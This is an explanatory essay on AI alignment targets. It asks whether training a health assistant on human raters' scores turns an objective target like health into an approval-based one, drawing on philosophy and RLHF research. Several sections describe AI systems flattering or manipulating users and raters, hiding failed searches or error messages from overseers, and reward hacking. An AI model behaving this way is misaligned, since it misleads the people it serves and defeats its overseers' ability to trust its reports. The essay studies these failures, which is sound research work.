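# Human raters and the manipulability of objective AI targets

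## What makes an AI target objective, and how does it become a training score?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) divides the work into a technical part, getting values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, deciding what those values or principles should be. The values or principles that developers choose are the system's target.

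Most alignment work has used a target based on what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach as dominant in both theory and practice. One known difficulty is that preferences change, and an AI system that talks with people can itself change what they want and approve of. Partly for that reason, some researchers would instead aim AI systems at what is good for people, such as their health, whether or not they want it.

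A target is *attitude-based* if success means that someone wants, approves of or is satisfied with the result. It is *objective* if success does not depend on anyone wanting or approving of the result. A restaurant recommendation meant to please the diner has an attitude-based target. A treatment for high blood pressure has an objective one, because whether the pressure falls does not depend on what the patient thinks of the treatment. An objective target can still be imprecise or disputed. People can disagree about whether health is the right aim, and doctors can disagree about how to achieve it.

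### Six things an assistant could aim at

Gabriel distinguishes six candidate targets. The table applies them to an invented case in which a man with high blood pressure asks an assistant to order his usual Friday takeaway, which is very salty, and mistypes the name of the dish.

| Target | The system does what... | The takeaway |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | Searches for the dish exactly as he typed it |
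| Expressed intentions | the person means | Corrects the typing error and orders the dish |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour shows he prefers | Adds the large fries he always ends up adding |
| Informed preferences | he would want if he were rational and informed | Orders what he would pick if he knew what the salt does to him |
| Interest or well-being | is best for him, objectively speaking | Looks for a meal that keeps his blood pressure down |
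| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Perhaps warns him about the salt and leaves the choice to him |

Instructions, intentions and revealed preferences are clearly attitude-based. Gabriel objects that revealed preferences can be irrational, malicious or based on false information. They can also be "adaptive", meaning that people who live with poverty or discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. A system that satisfies those lowered hopes helps sustain those conditions.

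Informed preferences are harder to classify as objective or subjective, because they may be attitudes that nobody actually has. They still differ from well-being. In an example from the philosopher John Rawls, a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. An assistant that targeted her informed preferences would help her count, while one that targeted her well-being might not. The values target can be objective or subjective, depending on what the values are, and Gabriel adds that in practice a system would follow beliefs about value.

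Interest, or well-being, is the clearest objective target of the six. As Gabriel reads them, most accounts of well-being include goods that an outsider can partly check, such as physical health, nutrition, shelter and education, along with autonomy and a sense of self-worth, which are much harder to check. He sees two advantages over preferences. A system with this target would not help people harm themselves, and in a group it would be less likely to harm others. He grants that researchers cannot observe a person's interest directly and can only collect data on what people believe is good for them and on what tends to make lives go well. He ends up favouring principles that combine several of the six, because a theft may be in the thief's interest, and the target does not settle whose interests count or how to trade them off.

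Philosophers have a longer-running dispute about what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the answers into hedonism (the balance of pleasure over pain), desire theories (getting what one desires) and objective list theories (a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship). According to PhilPapers' *Well-Being*, subjective theories hold that something is good for you only if you have a favourable attitude towards it, or would have one under ideal conditions. Theories based on informed preferences are therefore subjective. In *The Desirability of the Good*, Reichlin (2025) defends an objective list that includes health. He argues that health makes people's lives better even though healthy people seldom rejoice in it and may not notice it. He treats the fact that nearly everyone desires health as evidence that it is good, not as what makes it good.

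A developer who picks health as a target doesn't need to resolve most of this dispute, because hedonists also have reason to want healthy arteries.

### Why an objective target looks safer

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than repeatedly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and goes along with the fast food. The measurement is accurate, because Alice really is satisfied, but this outcome might have horrified her when she made the original request.

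The paper also gives the problem a mathematical form. Let $\theta_t$ stand for a person's state of mind at step $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let $R_{\theta_t}$ be the score that a person in that state would give. A system that collects approval as it goes along maximises

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ the system's action. The system's actions can shift $\theta$, and $\theta$ decides the score. In a worked example, an AI system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now scores the first exposure at −100. The conspiracy theorist he then becomes scores each further one at +100. After three steps the total stands at +100, and over any horizon longer than two steps the highest-scoring policy is to convert Bob and carry on. (A *policy* is the system that developers are training, seen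 as a rule for choosing outputs.)

A health score $h(s)$ would depend on the state $s$ of Alice's body and not on $\theta$. Calming Alice would raise $h$ only if it changed her body or her habits, for instance by getting her to take her tablets, in which case she would actually be healthier. Convincing her that she is healthy would not by itself raise the score. This is the core of the safety case for objective targets, but the case is limited. An objective target removes the reward for changing people's attitudes instead of benefiting them, but a system could still manipulate people in order to benefit them, for example by frightening Alice into exercise.

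Developers could keep an attitude-based target but freeze it, so that everything is judged by what the person wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues also consider this option, using the example of a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie, who begins by endorsing unhealthy thought patterns. Under the frozen target, the chatbot should be expected to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them later. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so risk-averse that in many settings the only acceptable behaviour is to do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, a system that respects people's agency looks the same as one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

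Several other papers from 2026 argue for changing the target, for different reasons. *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out that users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a workshop paper, rejects aggregated preferences in favour of competence within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. In a conference paper on well-being, also titled *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the more modest proposal that AI providers should offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term well-being.

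Only some of the listed outcomes are objective under the definitions above. More accurate beliefs would count, but reduced regret would not, because regret is an attitude and an assistant could talk the user out of it.

### From a person's health to a number

Suppose a company builds a health-advice assistant whose target is the user's long-term health. The natural score would be how healthy users are ten years later, but training cannot wait that long. As Anderson and colleagues explain, such outcomes arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so developers replace them with denser signals that are available immediately.

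That signal is often a human judgment of the answer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a policy to score well on human judgments, or on a model's predictions of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes its reward from an environment, such as the points in a game. In RLHF, the reward comes from a learned model of human judgments instead (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For the health assistant, the steps from standard to changed behaviour are as follows.

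**From standard to criteria.** Someone at the company has already made one judgment, that health is the thing to aim at. But "long-term health" is too broad to grade an answer with, so someone has to write down what a good answer looks like. A *rubric* is a list of weighted written criteria for scoring an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use four grades of criterion with fixed weights. Say a man of 58 writes that his chest has felt tight on the stairs since he joined a gym, and asks whether he has pulled a muscle. An invented rubric with their weights might be:

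- tells him to have his heart checked promptly (Essential, 1.0)
- names the signs that call for an ambulance (Important, 0.7)
- uses plain language (Optional, 0.3)
- avoids blaming a muscle without grounds (Pitfall, 0.9)

The score is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the weight of all of them:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\hat{y}$ is the answer, and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The value $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. An answer in stiff medical prose that meets every criterion except plain language scores 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90. A friendly note advising him to rest the muscle scores 0.3/2.9, or about 0.10. The criteria and weights originate in human judgments about what serves health. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question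 from reference answers that stood in for expert supervision.

Once the criteria are set, a person or an AI model must decide whether an answer meets them, or which of two answers is better. A *rater* is a person, expert or lay, who scores or compares a system's outputs. A *model judge* is an AI model that does the scoring, often against written criteria. Some papers, including *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), call it a verifier. *Evaluator* covers both raters and model judges. A rater's judgment enters the score directly, while a model judge applies criteria that people or other models wrote, in a way it learned in training.

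In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert explains that developers collect comparisons because people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. He says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and gives the example of choosing between two short poems about a goldfish. Health advice is different because the man on the stairs either has a heart problem or does not, and there is a fact about which answer would serve him better, though the rater doesn't have it when choosing. A rater's preference may be all that makes one poem better than another, but it is at most evidence of which medical advice is better.

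This stage already exists on a large scale. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week. More than 260 physicians in 60 countries help define a good response. They have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that the physicians' work is used in training as well as evaluation.

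**From verdicts to a reward model.** A training run produces far more answers than raters can read. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, which predicts raters' judgments and whose predictions serve as the training score. For comparisons they generally use a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The right side turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a two-point lead for $A$ gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices that raters made. The data don't include the user's later health. This step adds no new human judgment, but anything that influenced the raters can pass into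 the scores. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's psychology and culture, and the on-screen interface as influences that are all compressed into one number.

Developers who have a rubric and a model judge can skip the reward model and use the judge's score directly in training. If a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and code, they don't need a judge either. Gunjal and colleagues treat this kind of check as a rubric with a single criterion.

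In Gunjal and colleagues' setup, the policy writes sixteen answers to each question, and a model judge scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats with the changed policy. People chose the algorithm and its settings, but no person judges anything during the update.

The update depends only on the score. If warm, confident answers score well for reasons unrelated to anyone's heart health, the policy becomes warmer and more confident. *Reward hacking* means raising the training score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It can happen without an evaluator whom the system can fool. In the video game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded for points circled indefinitely, collecting a high score without finishing the race. The fault was in using points as the reward. With the health assistant,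 the fault could also be in the grader's judgment, since an answer can score higher because it is better for the man on the stairs or because it impresses the grader more.

The score alone cannot separate those two cases, so researchers who want to detect reward hacking generally compare the score with a *reference judgment*, which is slower or better informed than the judgment used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses the majority vote of a panel. A reference judgment can also be wrong about the man's heart.

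## Does relying on raters turn an objective standard into an attitude-based one?

The company with the health assistant has chosen health as its target, but it trains the assistant on raters' scores. A critic could say that the company is still training for approval, just from raters instead of users.

### The argument, premise by premise

The critic's argument runs as follows.

1. Training changes a policy only in response to its score.
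2. For most benefits, the score comes from someone's judgment of the output, either directly or through a model that learned from such judgments.
3. A judgment is an attitude, and the output partly causes it.
4. So training favours outputs that produce favourable attitudes in evaluators, whether or not those outputs produce the benefit.
5. So the system has an attitude-based target, whatever its developers call it.

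Premise 1 describes the algorithm. Premise 2 has exceptions, such as mathematics problems that a program can check, but it holds for most health advice within the time a training run allows. As for premise 3, the rater knows about the man with the tight chest only from the question and the answer, so the answer's wording and tone affect the verdict along with its medical content. Kazeev and Phan, in their workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, say that raters without expertise use fluency, confidence, length and surface plausibility as stand-ins for quality.

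Gabriel seems to support the critic when he writes that, in practice, AI would "have to be aligned with some set of beliefs ...", and not with value itself. He was writing about moral values, but the same holds for health, because the company can only train on what somebody believes to be healthy. Gabriel doesn't draw the critic's conclusion, however. One reason he gives for following people's beliefs about value is that these beliefs may reliably track something real, which they could do only if value were something other than the beliefs.

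Step 4 follows from the premises, and the effect need not be small. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, discusses a claim by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Random errors would largely cancel out over many ratings, but systematic errors remain, and a reward model that predicts raters well will predict those errors too. One speaker adds that whenever the ratings differ during training from what they are meant to measure, a system gets more reward by pursuing the ratings. The other speaker doubts that this would become the system's only motivation, because early in training it might pick up simpler aims, such as not hurting people, before it had a detailed model of the rating process. This doubt is about what the system ends up pursuing, so it doesn't count against step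 4, which is only about which outputs training favours.

Step 5 also assumes that a system's target is whatever its training favours. The CoastRunners agent shows why that is doubtful. Its training favoured circling for points, but observers concluded that the training had gone wrong, not that circling was the aim of a boat race. They could conclude this only because they had in mind an aim separate from the score.

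The word "attitude" also changes meaning between premise 3 and step 5. Philosophers often count beliefs as attitudes, and the premise is true in that wide sense, because a rater who thinks one answer would help the man more has an attitude towards that answer. An attitude-based target involves only wanting, approving and being satisfied. Liking one of the answers can be unwise, but it can't be false in the way that a belief about what would help the man can.

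Raters don't cleanly separate what they believe from what they like. Someone who rates one medical answer above another may be reporting a belief about medicine, a liking for the prose, or a mix of the two that they couldn't untangle if asked.

### Evidence of a benefit, and what makes it a benefit

Plato's *Euthyphro* contains the standard treatment of this kind of problem. In the Perseus Digital Library translation, Euthyphro proposes that the holy is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love holy things because they are holy, or whether the things are holy because the gods love them. Euthyphro chooses the first. But a thing is dear to the gods because they love it. Since being holy explains the gods' love and being dear to them results from it, the two can't be the same property, even if exactly the same things have both. Socrates complains that Euthyphro has mentioned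 something that happens to holiness without saying what holiness is.

Applied to raters, the Euthyphro question is whether they approve of an answer because it would help the patient, or whether it helps the patient because they approve of it. The second option is hardly credible for health, since favourable ratings can't open a blocked artery. Raters also make mistakes, whereas the gods in Euthyphro's definition love all and only what is holy. But even if raters approved of exactly the answers that help patients, helping a patient would still be different from winning approval.

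Modern philosophers have made the point more exact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* presents an account by the philosopher Crispin Wright, which begins from an equivalence:

$$x \text{ is } F \iff S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is } F, \text{ under conditions } C$$

Here $x$ is a thing, $F$ a quality and $S$ a person who judges. The equivalence may hold for both squareness and redness, but Wright asks which side determines the other. A surface is square whatever anyone thinks, so even a careful observer in good light could be wrong about it. On Wright's account of colour, the judgments of normal observers in good conditions determine what is red, so those judgments can't be wrong. Redness is then *response-dependent*. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) describes such an account as identifying an attribute with a disposition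 to produce certain responses in certain beings under certain conditions. *Response Dependence* notes that an equivalence between moral truth and people's responses under ideal conditions still leaves open Socrates' question of which determines the other. Anyone who thinks the responses determine the truth needs a separate argument for that.

In the health assistant example, a rater's approval can be *evidence* that an answer benefits the man, or it can *constitute* the benefit, meaning that the approval is what makes the answer beneficial. Step 5 requires approval to constitute the benefit, but premises 1 to 3 don't support that claim.

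The approval of paid raters seldom constitutes success, even when the target is attitude-based. A contractor who rates a restaurant recommendation is only guessing whether it will satisfy the diner. The same is true under theories of welfare that give attitudes the largest role. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports the view that satisfying a person's informed preferences constitutes that person's welfare, rather than merely indicating it. This view gives no reason to think that a contractor's preferences constitute the patient's welfare.

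### Ratings as evidence

Economists faced a version of this problem before AI developers did. Welfare economists measure how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer, but people sometimes prefer what is worse for them. Hausman (2011), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, concluded that welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences, but that economists can still use preferences as evidence of it. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, made this use conditional on people being concerned with their own interests and being reasonably good judges of what serves them.

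Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, breaks this down into three requirements. A person must have true beliefs about the options, be competent at judging what is good for her, and aim at her own good when she chooses. If she knows that a drink contains arsenic, understands that dying would be bad for her and is looking after herself, she won't drink it, and an observer can learn something about her welfare from that choice. The observer learns much less if she has never heard of arsenic, or if she drinks it to prove to the authorities that a city's water supply is poisoned.

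Raters of health advice need something similar. They must understand what an answer recommends and what would happen if the man followed it, know enough about chest pain, and judge what would help him rather than how pleasant the answer is to read. An assistant's answer can interfere with each of these. It can cite a study that doesn't exist, rely on a point of cardiology that the rater can't follow, or be so charming that the rater grades it on charm.

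When that happens, a developer with a health target has a reason to distrust the score. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues similarly that public policy has little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of welfare. A developer whose target is the raters' approval can't use this reasoning, because a rater who has been charmed still approves.

On the evidential view, developers need to know something about health from another source before they can know that ratings are good evidence of it. Hersch reports that Hausman accepts the parallel point about welfare. An economist can't treat preferences as evidence without "some notion of what is good for people", and Hausman relies on platitudes for that notion, such as that illness makes people worse off. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*,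 replies that this doesn't yet solve the problem, because someone still has to show that preferences are reliable enough.

Hersch objects that the platitudes support too many measures. They justify treating life-satisfaction surveys and life expectancy as evidence of well-being as much as they justify treating preferences that way. When those measures disagree about a policy, the evidential account doesn't settle which one to follow. Ratings and blood tests could disagree in the same way. Doctors can often work out which to trust about chest pain, but there may be no agreed way to choose between measures of how well someone's life is going overall. Developers who have only ratings can call them evidence without ever finding out whether they are.

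### How developers treat their raters

Whether raters serve as evidence also depends on how developers use them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the developers' own judgments to cases the developers have no time for. They can supply evidence about some fact. Or, if they are representative of the public, they can have authority to decide on its behalf, as a sort of "mini-legislature".

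Coyne argues that the right role for raters depends mainly on the standard behind the question. The correct dose of a medicine doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so raters supply evidence about it. Whether a phrase is offensive depends on what a community thinks, and raters can supply evidence of that too. Whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer for raters to identify, and Coyne thinks developers may reasonably follow their own taste.

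The choice affects how a company should select raters and use their answers. For the dose, it should look for raters who know about medicines, ask them what they think is true, and treat agreement as a good sign. For offensiveness, it should recruit a sample that resembles the community and preserve the spread of opinion, which is part of what it wants to learn.

Coyne cites InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, as a case where raters extend the developers' judgments. Its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. If a company announced that its target was health but chose raters in the same way, it would in effect be training towards its staff's opinions about health, unless the staff deferred to medical evidence. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch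 misattribution, and warns that it can make responsibility for harmful outputs seem to move from the developers to the raters.

So step 5 can be true of a particular company. If a company would keep its highest-rated advice because raters like it, even after learning that the advice leaves patients worse off, its target is approval. But using raters doesn't by itself commit a company to doing that.

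### Two answers to the man with the tight chest

None of this changes the training pressure in step 4. Suppose the assistant can give the man either of two answers. In answer A, it tells him to have his heart checked promptly, lists the signs that call for an ambulance, and admits that it can't rule out heart trouble from a message. In answer B, it is warmer and more confident, explains at length how new gym members strain their chest muscles, and mentions a doctor near the end. The invented figures below put benefit and approval on the same scale from 0 to 1, so approval can be read as the raters' estimate of the benefit.

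| | True benefit | Raters' approval | Raters' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Answer B | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.35 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives answer A. Then

$$\text{expected score} = 0.70p + 0.85(1-p) = 0.85 - 0.15p$$

$$\text{expected benefit} = 0.80p + 0.50(1-p) = 0.50 + 0.30p$$

Training raises the score, so it pushes $p$ towards zero and the policy settles on B. If the policy starts by giving each answer half the time, the score rises from 0.775 to 0.85 while the benefit falls from 0.65 to 0.50, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

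B wins because the gap between the raters' two errors (0.45) is larger than the gap in benefit (0.30). A could win even with imperfect raters. If better information halved both errors, A would score 0.75 and B would score 0.675, so training would select A.

If the target were instead the raters' approval and every number stayed the same, the training run would be identical at every step and end with the same policy. The only difference is that B would be the better answer and the run would have succeeded.

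That difference matters once someone learns more. Suppose a cardiologist shows the raters records of men with similar symptoms, and the men who received answers like B saw a doctor too late. The raters can now see that they overrated B. The developers can discard those ratings and retrain because the raters were trying to judge what would help the man and got it wrong, a reason the raters themselves would accept.

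In Carroll and colleagues' example, a user named Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and then gives a high score to each new exposure. Someone might correct Bob's false beliefs about the world, but he isn't mistaken about what he approves of. If the target is Bob's approval, a developer who wants to ignore his new scores needs a reason to side with the earlier Bob, and the later Bob would reject that reason. *Constructive Alignment* finds that methods for learning human preferences hide this problem by representing preferences as a single objective whose authority doesn't change over time. When raters change their minds about chest pain, the developer only has to decide which raters were right about the heart, not whether the earlier or later ones have more authority.

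This makes correction possible, but somebody still has to notice the error, which could take years. The policy keeps giving answer B until the developers retrain it. If nobody ever checks, a company that aims at health and one that aims at approval will release the same assistant.

### Measurement involves judgment too

A defender of objective targets might reply that the critic's argument would also make plainly objective targets attitude-based. A nurse makes a judgment when reading a blood-pressure monitor. Other people judged that the monitor was accurate, that a certain reading counts as high, and that blood pressure was worth measuring. If a judgment anywhere in the process made a target attitude-based, keeping a freezer at −18 °C would be an attitude-based target too.

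This is a good reply to step 5, but it doesn't answer step 4. The training pressure exists because an answer can affect the rater's judgment without affecting the man's health. The nurse may never see the assistant's answer, and its wording can hardly change her reading except by changing what the man does. The rater sees only the wording. Whether the system's outputs can influence the judgment behind a score therefore matters more than how much judgment the score involves.

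Earlier in the *Euthyphro*, Socrates distinguishes disagreements that people can settle by counting, measuring or weighing from those that make them enemies, which are about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, good and bad. A health target involves both kinds of question. Asking which of two answers prevents more heart attacks is closer to weighing, while asking whether an extra year of life is worth a joyless diet is a question about what is good. Kazeev and Phan grant that grading by outcomes requires people to choose an outcome, but people make that choice before a training run starts, so the policy can't raise its score during the run by swaying them.

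People can also set a standard by agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. Such a norm gets its authority partly from people's attitudes. But if the agreed norm is to refer every patient with chest pain on the same day, whether answer B complies is a question of fact, and a rater who says it does is wrong.

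### Goods that include attitudes

Some goods that look objective consist partly of attitudes. Gabriel's examples of well-being include autonomy and a sense of self-worth, which is an attitude people have towards themselves.

Self-worth can still technically meet the definition of an objective target. Success would depend on how the man regards himself, not on whether he wanted or approved of the result. He might gain self-worth from a hard conversation that he would rather have avoided. But a health score looked safer because it didn't depend on the state of mind, $\theta$, and a self-worth score has to. If an assistant flattered the man into thinking better of himself, his self-worth would have risen, and a rater who reported the rise would be correct. To count this as a failure, developers would have to add a requirement to the target, for instance that the man's opinion of himself should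 have some basis in what he has done.

Kazeev and Phan see this as a general danger of training on outcomes. People's inflated views of their own abilities and prospects help sustain their motivation and well-being, so a system rewarded only for outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies. They propose making honesty a limit on what the system may do, rather than one more good it can trade against others.

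Autonomy is less exposed because a man may feel in charge of his life while his assistant hides half of his options from him. He would lack autonomy despite the feeling, and someone else could in principle discover the hidden options. Relief from pain is clearly part of health, but it is more exposed because it consists in how the patient feels, and his doctor depends heavily on what he reports.

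Measuring an attitude can also change it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty for accounts of colour. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room, and it turns green when an observer switches on the light to see its colour. The observer would then be wrong to conclude that it was green in the dark. Asking a man to think carefully about whether his life is worthwhile could change his opinion in the same way. If the assistant does the asking, it can also choose a question that gets a more favourable answer.

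For goods like these, an objective target offers much less protection against manipulation than it does for blood pressure. But a rater who reads a conversation and concludes that the man's self-worth has improved is still giving evidence about him, and can still be wrong.

### Idealised attitudes

Comparing health only with raw approval is unfair to attitude-based targets. A developer could instead aim at what the man would approve of if he understood his condition, had time to think and nobody had tried to persuade him. Gabriel's informed preferences are one such target. Answer B may fail by this standard too, because the man would probably not approve of it if he knew the state of his heart. Similarly, even if redness depends on observers, a colour-blind observer, or a normal one in bad light, can be wrong about what is red. Attitude-based targets therefore also allow for mistakes and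 corrections, provided the attitudes are idealised.

Philosophers also block manipulation by *rigidifying* a standard, which means tying it to the responses people actually have now. If wrongness depends on what people as they are now would disapprove of, a drug that made everybody enjoy cruelty wouldn't make cruelty acceptable. Freezing a user's preferences works similarly, and has the drawback that Carroll and colleagues found in Charlie's case. Idealised attitudes can improve on a person's original ones, but then someone has to say which changes are improvements.

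For colour, this is fairly easy. As the Encyclopedia reports, Wright asks for a surface in full view, in good light and not too far away, and for an attentive observer with normal eyesight. Good light is the light outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. An observer can check these conditions without knowing what colour the surface is.

No comparable list exists for a man deciding what to do about his heart. A film of bypass surgery might inform him, or it might just frighten him. If developers settle such cases by asking which conditions would lead him to choose what is good for him, they are relying on an objective standard. Idealising without limit also lets in objective standards. If we could invent any beings we liked and count their responses, even squareness would be response-dependent, because we can imagine a being that responds to all and only square things.

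The idealised man doesn't exist, so an assistant can't persuade him, but he can't rate its answers either. Someone has to estimate what he would say, and a persuasive answer can distort that estimate just as it can distort an estimate of the risk to the man's heart. With both kinds of target, the system can't influence the standard during training, but it can influence the evaluator who applies it.

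They differ in what people can find out later. A scan or a heart attack will show whether the raters were right about answer B, but nothing that happens to the man will show as directly what he would have approved of under conditions that never occurred. This is an advantage of health, not of objective targets in general. Friendship appears on many lists of objective goods, yet no test settles whether a friendship is a good one. Some plainly attitude-based targets are also easy to check. The restaurant can usually find out whether the diner enjoyed the meal by asking.

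## When does a system gain by influencing its evaluators?

A persuasive answer can mislead a rater about what would help the man with the tight chest. To see when that pays, write the score for an output as its true benefit plus the evaluator's error:

$$\text{score}_t = b_t + e(o_t, v_t, j_t, \theta_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the benefit of output $o_t$, $v_t$ is the evidence that the evaluator sees, $j_t$ is the person or model who judges, and $\theta_t$ is that evaluator's state of mind, including beliefs and standards. Developers want training to raise $b_t$. It can also raise the error, by three routes:

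- The output can persuade the evaluator about itself, as answer B did with its confident account of strained chest muscles.
- The system can affect who judges or what they see. An assistant might leave a failed search out of its report, or write in a way that drives strict raters to quit.
- The system can change how evaluators judge later outputs. Months of long, confident answers might teach raters to treat a short, honest one as careless.

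*Evaluator independence* means that a system cannot raise its score by influencing the evaluator, except by doing better on the target. Evaluators can still learn from what they read. If a sound answer teaches a rater some cardiology that helps her mark it more accurately, its score still reflects its quality.

### Persuasion needs no plan

Persuasion is the easiest way for a system to gain by influencing its evaluators, because the reward comes immediately after the output. If the policy sometimes drops a caveat by chance and raters like the result, training will make it drop caveats more often. This can happen even if the policy has no representation of the raters and no aim of misleading them.

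*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would raise performance, *revealed* if the learner would come to perform the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually performs it. When raters overrate misleading answers by more than those answers lose in benefit compared with honest ones, the incentive to mislead is present, and ordinary training reveals it. Whether a particular system pursues it depends on factors such as how often misleading answers turn up during training, and has to be tested by experiment.

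A system that can plan has more ways to influence raters, such as working out what a particular rater finds convincing. But a system may mislead raters even if its developer has shown that it doesn't plan.

### Work that the evaluator cannot see

Raters often see only part of what a system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who has to infer the rest. Let $\vec{s}$ be what really happened, $\vec{o}$ what the rater observed, and $G$ the true value of a course of events. When each course of events produces one definite observation, the value that RLHF learns is

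$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}\,')$$

where $B(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{o})$ is the probability the rater gives to $\vec{s}\,'$ after seeing $\vec{o}$. Even with unlimited comparisons, training therefore favours the policy whose work looks best on average. In the paper's main example an agent installs software and the rater reads a log. The agent can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log, and if the rater seldom suspects this, training favours hiding the errors.

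An invented case with the health assistant has the same structure. The assistant searches a database to check whether a new tablet is safe with the man's other medicines, and the search fails. If it admits this, he asks a pharmacist, and the answer is worth 0.4. If it stays silent, the answer is worth 0.2. A rater who sees no mention of a failure believes with probability $q$ that the assistant hid one, and otherwise assumes that the search went well, which would make the answer worth 0.8. Silence then scores

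$$0.2q + 0.8(1-q) = 0.8 - 0.6q$$

which beats 0.4 whenever $q$ is below two-thirds. The rater has to be very suspicious before honesty pays.

Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the rater knew which policy produced the work and reasoned perfectly, a case they call unrealistic. Suppose one search in ten fails. A rater who knew the policy would rate a hiding assistant 0.74 on average and an honest one 0.76, their true values. A rater whose suspicion stays at $q = 0.1$ whatever the assistant does would rate the hiding assistant 0.74 and the honest one about 0.71. Hiding is rewarded because training changes the policy but not the rater's expectations.

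Suspicious raters cause a different problem. Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly the best, and would reject one that is, the chosen policy has at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, raters overestimate the policy more than they would the best one, and it looks better overall. In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the policy less than they would the best one, but it performs worse. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A health assistant with distrustful raters might list every search it ran when the man mainly needed to be told to see a doctor today.

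### When later scores count

Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed standards who carries nothing over from one comparison to the next. Once raters do carry things over, an output can also affect the scores of later outputs. Suppose an output costs $c$ in its own score but makes the rater more lenient, adding $g$ to each later score. The policy gains from this only if training credits that output with enough of the later scores, say $k$ of them:

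$$k\,g > c$$

If training scores every answer separately, $k$ is zero. An answer that makes the rater more lenient gets no credit for the higher scores that later answers receive. If the company trains against a frozen reward model, raters don't see the policy's outputs during that run. The policy can still exploit errors that the reward model learned, but it can't create new errors in raters' judgment until the company collects more ratings. The same condition often applies when an answer changes who judges, because a strict rater who quits in disgust has usually already scored the answer that made her quit.

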